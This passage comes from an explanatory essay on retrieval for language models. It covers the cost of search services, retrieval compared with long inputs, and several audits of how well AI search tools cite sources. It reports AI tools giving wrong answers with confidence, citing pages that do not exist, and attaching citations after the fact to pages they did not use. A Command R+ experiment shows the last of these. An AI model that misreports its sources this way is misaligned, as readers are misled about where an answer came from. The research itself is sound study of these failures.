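The cheap services nearly matched the expensive tools on fixed facts but were 4 to 5 points behind on changing ones, so people who need current answers have to pay more. The prices date from the time of the study and leave out the cost of running the model. Aboah Boateng and colleagues work at the delivery company DoorDash and were testing their own system for connecting models to outside search services.

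Reusing earlier search results saves more money. When GPT-4o received the same 500 questions a second time, stored results covered 99.4 percent of them. The average wait fell from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds, and the search cost fell to almost nothing. But stored results can become outdated, so the system sets an expiry time for each one, with a shorter time for questions about recent events.

A carefully prepared index also takes more work to build and update than plain text. Tang and colleagues describe methods that use a language model to split each document where the subject changes, write questions that each document might answer, or turn a collection into a network of people, places and events with a summary of each cluster. Adding documents requires repeating some of this work. Some companies also organise documents under a hand-written set of categories, which experts must revise as the field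 changes.

The developers paid for both weights and text, so these prices don't show that text has replaced weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly without searching, and it also used search. The saving from retrieval is clearest for knowledge that changes often or belongs to one organisation, because repeatedly training a model on it would cost more than storing the documents. For widely known facts, a search adds a fee and a delay to a question the model may be able to answer without it. On DoorDash's own task of working out what shoppers want, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 91.1 percent of the time without search and 93.9 percent with Serper, at 11 cents per thousand queries.

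### Retrieval and long inputs

The third claim compares retrieval with a newer alternative, which is to skip the retriever and put the whole collection in the model's input. Some models can now take a million tokens, enough for a modest collection. This avoids errors caused by a search failing to return a relevant document.

The cost depends on how much text the model reads for each question. If a company's manuals total 500,000 tokens and a retriever picks ten passages of 300 tokens each, the model reads 3,000 tokens with retrieval and 500,000 without it, about 170 times as many. A provider can save the processed form of a long input and reuse it, which reduces the cost of asking many questions about the same manuals. Like stored search results, the saved form goes out of date whenever a manual changes.

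Large collections do not fit in a model's context window, so putting the whole collection there cannot replace retrieval. DPR's copy of Wikipedia had 21 million passages of 100 words. A context window of a million tokens would hold less than a two-thousandth of it, and the web is far larger.

Adding more text also eventually stops helping. Vu and colleagues found that GPT-4's strict score on FreshQA was 61.4 percent with one search result, 70.6 with five, 75.6 with ten and 77.6 with fifteen. On SimpleQA, Aboah Boateng and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved from 76.8 percent with two results to 84.8 with ten, then slipped to 83.2 with fifteen, while GPT-4o-mini was still improving slightly at fifteen. For questions with a single short answer, a few well-chosen pages gave most of the benefit. Tang and colleagues also note that models can't make full use of a long input.

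Other questions depend on a whole document, such as whether a contract ever contradicts itself. The ten passages most similar to that question probably won't include both conflicting clauses. Giving the model the whole document works better for such a question, if the document fits in the input.

Agents have made retrieval harder to separate from the use of long inputs. An agent that searches repeatedly adds each batch of results to its input, which makes the input long. Some agents, such as Gemini Deep Research, then use retrieval to search what they have already read.

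## Whether answers became traceable and truer

Retrieval was also meant to let people trace answers to their sources and to make more answers true. Search assistants now attach links to much of what they write, so readers can usually find some source, but checking whether it supports the answer takes more work.

### What a link can mean

Suppose an assistant answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and adds a link. The link could mean any of four things:

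- **The page exists.** The link opens a real page and not an error message.
- **The page is relevant.** It deals with Berlin, though perhaps only with the city's nightlife.
- **The page supports the claim.** It states that Berlin is the capital, or something from which this follows.
- **The model used the page.** The page affected what the model wrote. Otherwise the model may have recalled the answer from its weights and then looked for a page that agreed.

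A reader can check the first three by reading the page, but not the fourth, because the answer and the link look the same whether or not the model used the page. Use does not guarantee support, since a model can draw on a page and misreport it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the Berlin example to distinguish a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which must also have influenced it.

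### Three audits

When Rao and colleagues counted invented links in deep research reports, they tested only whether pages existed. Other researchers have tested support.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, examined the first public products. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and NeevaAI, which showed its answers inside an ordinary page of search results. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Trained annotators compared the answers with the linked pages, which gave two measures:

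citation recall = sentences that their links fully support / sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = links that support their sentence / all links

For example, an answer might have three such sentences and three links, all attached to the first sentence. If two of the links support that sentence, recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3.

On average, recall was 51.5 percent and precision was 74.5 percent. Perplexity had the highest recall, at 68.7 percent, while YouChat, which often gave no links, had 11.1 percent. One answer in the study repeated the mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope from Google's advertisement for Bard. It linked to a NASA page about the first planet outside the solar system that Webb confirmed. The page was relevant but did not support the claim, though the link let a reader discover the error.

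Products with more accurate links got lower ratings for helpfulness, with a correlation of −0.96 across only four products. Copying from web pages may explain this. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its links supported those statements, but they didn't answer the question.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

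The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for xAI's Grok 3. Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool could not always have found the article, but it could have reported that it hadn't. The researchers ran each query once, and few people use a search tool to identify a quotation. The test is therefore better evidence of how the tools behaved when they failed than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

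In the spring of 2026, three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis audited Google's AI Overviews by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of the searches. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

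| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages support the claim, at least in broad terms | 89.0 |
| No page mentions it | 7.0 |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7 |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4 |

In one of the contradictions, an overview described Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

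About 11 percent of claims therefore lacked support, but WashU (2026), the university's summary of the audit, describes this figure as an upper limit. The crawler skipped social media and video sites, so it missed any support there. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3 percent. Pages with weather forecasts and school closings had also changed by the time the crawler reached them.

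The websites that overviews cited had higher credibility scores on average than the full first page of ordinary results, though slightly lower than the top three. But Xu and colleagues found that source quality and summary accuracy were largely independent, so better sources would not remove the remaining errors.

### Why the audits do not show a trend

The supported share rose from half of all sentences in the 2023 audit to nine tenths of all claims in the 2026 audit, but much of that difference could come from the audits' rules. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if its own links supported it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, so some sentences that failed in 2023 would have passed under the later rule. Liu's annotators also judged whole sentences, which fail if any part lacks support, whereas Xu's team split sentences into separate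 facts.

The questions and products differed as well. Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat answered almost everything, including the essay questions. Google shows an overview only for some searches, and says it does so when it has high confidence in the answer. The Tow Center's figure measures how well tools identify articles, so it is not comparable with the other figures. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask successive versions of one product the same questions and judge the answers by the same rules.

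### Whether the model used the page

None of the three audits could establish whether a product had used the pages it cited. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions. The model judged which passages were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer again with citations.

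The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the bare phrase to a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers recorded whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The added phrase contains no fact, so a model that cites only what it used should ignore it. When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else.

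Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then looks for a document that seems to match. They write that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but their test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, which may be more or less often than a model adds ordinary citations after settling on an answer. They tested only one model, Command R+, and assumed that the planted phrase did not change how it reached its answer. The result is still good evidence that Command R+ placed many citations by matching words.

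Whether the model used the page it cites matters more for some purposes than others. A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital needs just a page that says so. Use matters more when the page is long or technical and the reader relies on the model to have understood it. It also matters for updating, since correcting a page won't change an answer that came from the model's weights.

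### Accuracy with and without search

Shuster and colleagues found in 2021 that retrieval greatly reduced false statements in conversation. The clearest comparison for later models comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Each question has one answer that should not change over time, and two people had to reach that answer independently, with web pages to support it.

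An answer counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the test can separate accuracy from truthfulness. GPT-4o, answering from its weights, was correct on 38.2 percent of the questions and incorrect on 60.8 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on only 28.9 percent but incorrect on 36.1, because it declined far more often. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that penalises errors:

score = share correct − p × share incorrect

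Here p is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. GPT-4o leads when p is 0, but Claude leads when p is 1, with −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

Search affects these results far more than the choice of model does. In Aboah Boateng and colleagues' comparison, it raised the average share of correct answers from 30.8 to 87.7 percent. With search, GPT-4o was wrong on at most 12 percent of the questions.

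The gain from search is probably smaller on everyday questions, because SimpleQA's questions favour search. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong, which lowers the scores of models without search. They also kept only questions whose answers they had found on the web, and Wikipedia was a source for about four fifths of the questions. On FreshQA, search raised the same models' average by only about 16 points.

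Developers often report how their models perform with search off. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, is meant to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result at the time, 55.6 on a score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. The score is a fair measure of that knowledge but a poor guide to the accuracy of an assistant that searches.

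Short answers are also easier to grade than most of what assistants write. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions both separately and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life. Models were also more likely to make an error after an earlier one. An assistant's score on SimpleQA therefore doesn't show how many of the facts in a page-long answer are true.

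### Right answers with weak support

In April 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of AI Overviews that it had requested from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi published its own account in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). Oumi typed SimpleQA questions into Google and collected the overviews and the passages they linked to. It used one language model to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and a model of its own to check whether the passages supported every claim.

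Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3. About 91 percent gave the correct answer. But only 39 percent of all the overviews were correct and had support for every claim, while 52 percent were correct but made at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi had run the test on Gemini 2 a few months earlier, which allowed a comparison on 158 questions:

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
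|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52 | 38 |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37 | 56 |
| Incorrect | 11 | 6 |

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the 37 and 56 percent as shares of the correct answers, but in Oumi's figures they are shares of all 158 questions. The shares of correct answers are about 42 and 60 percent. Accuracy rose by only about eight questions, so chance could account for some of the gain, while the fall in support involves more than twenty questions.

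A stronger model might produce both changes. If Gemini 3 can answer more questions from its training, it can be right more often while relying less on the pages. Oumi's data can't confirm this, because nobody outside Google knows what text the model received.

Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that its answer key contains errors. It prefers SimpleQA Verified. Webb replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. The objection about errors has some merit, since Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, which could account for up to a third of the overviews that Oumi marked wrong. But correcting the key would mostly make the overviews look more accurate, and it would not affect the finding about support, which doesn't depend on the key.

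The objection about typical searches applies to both findings, and the Washington University audit gives some idea of how much it matters. In that audit, Xu and colleagues found support for 89 percent of claims, while Oumi found it for 67 percent in the same product and season. Xu's team used trending searches and checked claims against the full text of each page. Oumi used obscure questions and checked only the passage that a link pointed to, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. The 22-point gap also shows how much the choice of method can change such figures.

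The two studies agree more closely on whole answers. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 41.9 percent of overviews, about the same as Oumi's 39 percent. Xu's overviews had about 13 claims each, compared with Oumi's three. One unsupported detail fails an overview, so a long overview can fail even if nearly all of it is supported.

Many of the overviews that failed Oumi's test probably failed because of such details, though the answer itself may have been supported. An answer can also be right when its link doesn't support it, as when a model recalls that Berlin is the capital and links to a page on nightlife. One overview in Xu's audit listed AXS as a site where people could buy Coachella festival tickets. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim could still be true.

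Supported answers can be wrong because their sources are wrong. While checking SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and the History channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. An assistant that copies either date correctly has support for it, although at least one date must be wrong. Judging by Oumi's figures, support is only a modest guide to truth. Sources supported about 68 percent of the claims in overviews that answered correctly, and about half of those in overviews that answered incorrectly. Some of the supported claims in the incorrect overviews were presumably true background facts around a wrong answer.

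### How often readers follow the links

The median overview in the Washington University audit had 12 claims and 8 links, so few readers are likely to check them all. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent and increased searches that ended without any click by 33 percent. People were no more satisfied with the results. The experiment shows that many people stop at the answer, though how often they opened the links inside the overviews was not counted.

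For those people, links may increase trust in an answer more than they help check it, as the WebGPT researchers feared in 2021. In a report quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, the BBC said its name makes people more likely to trust an answer, even when the answer is wrong. Visible links can also have the opposite effect. The Miami Herald describes a user named Punwasi, who saw a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" beneath an overview that the article contradicted.
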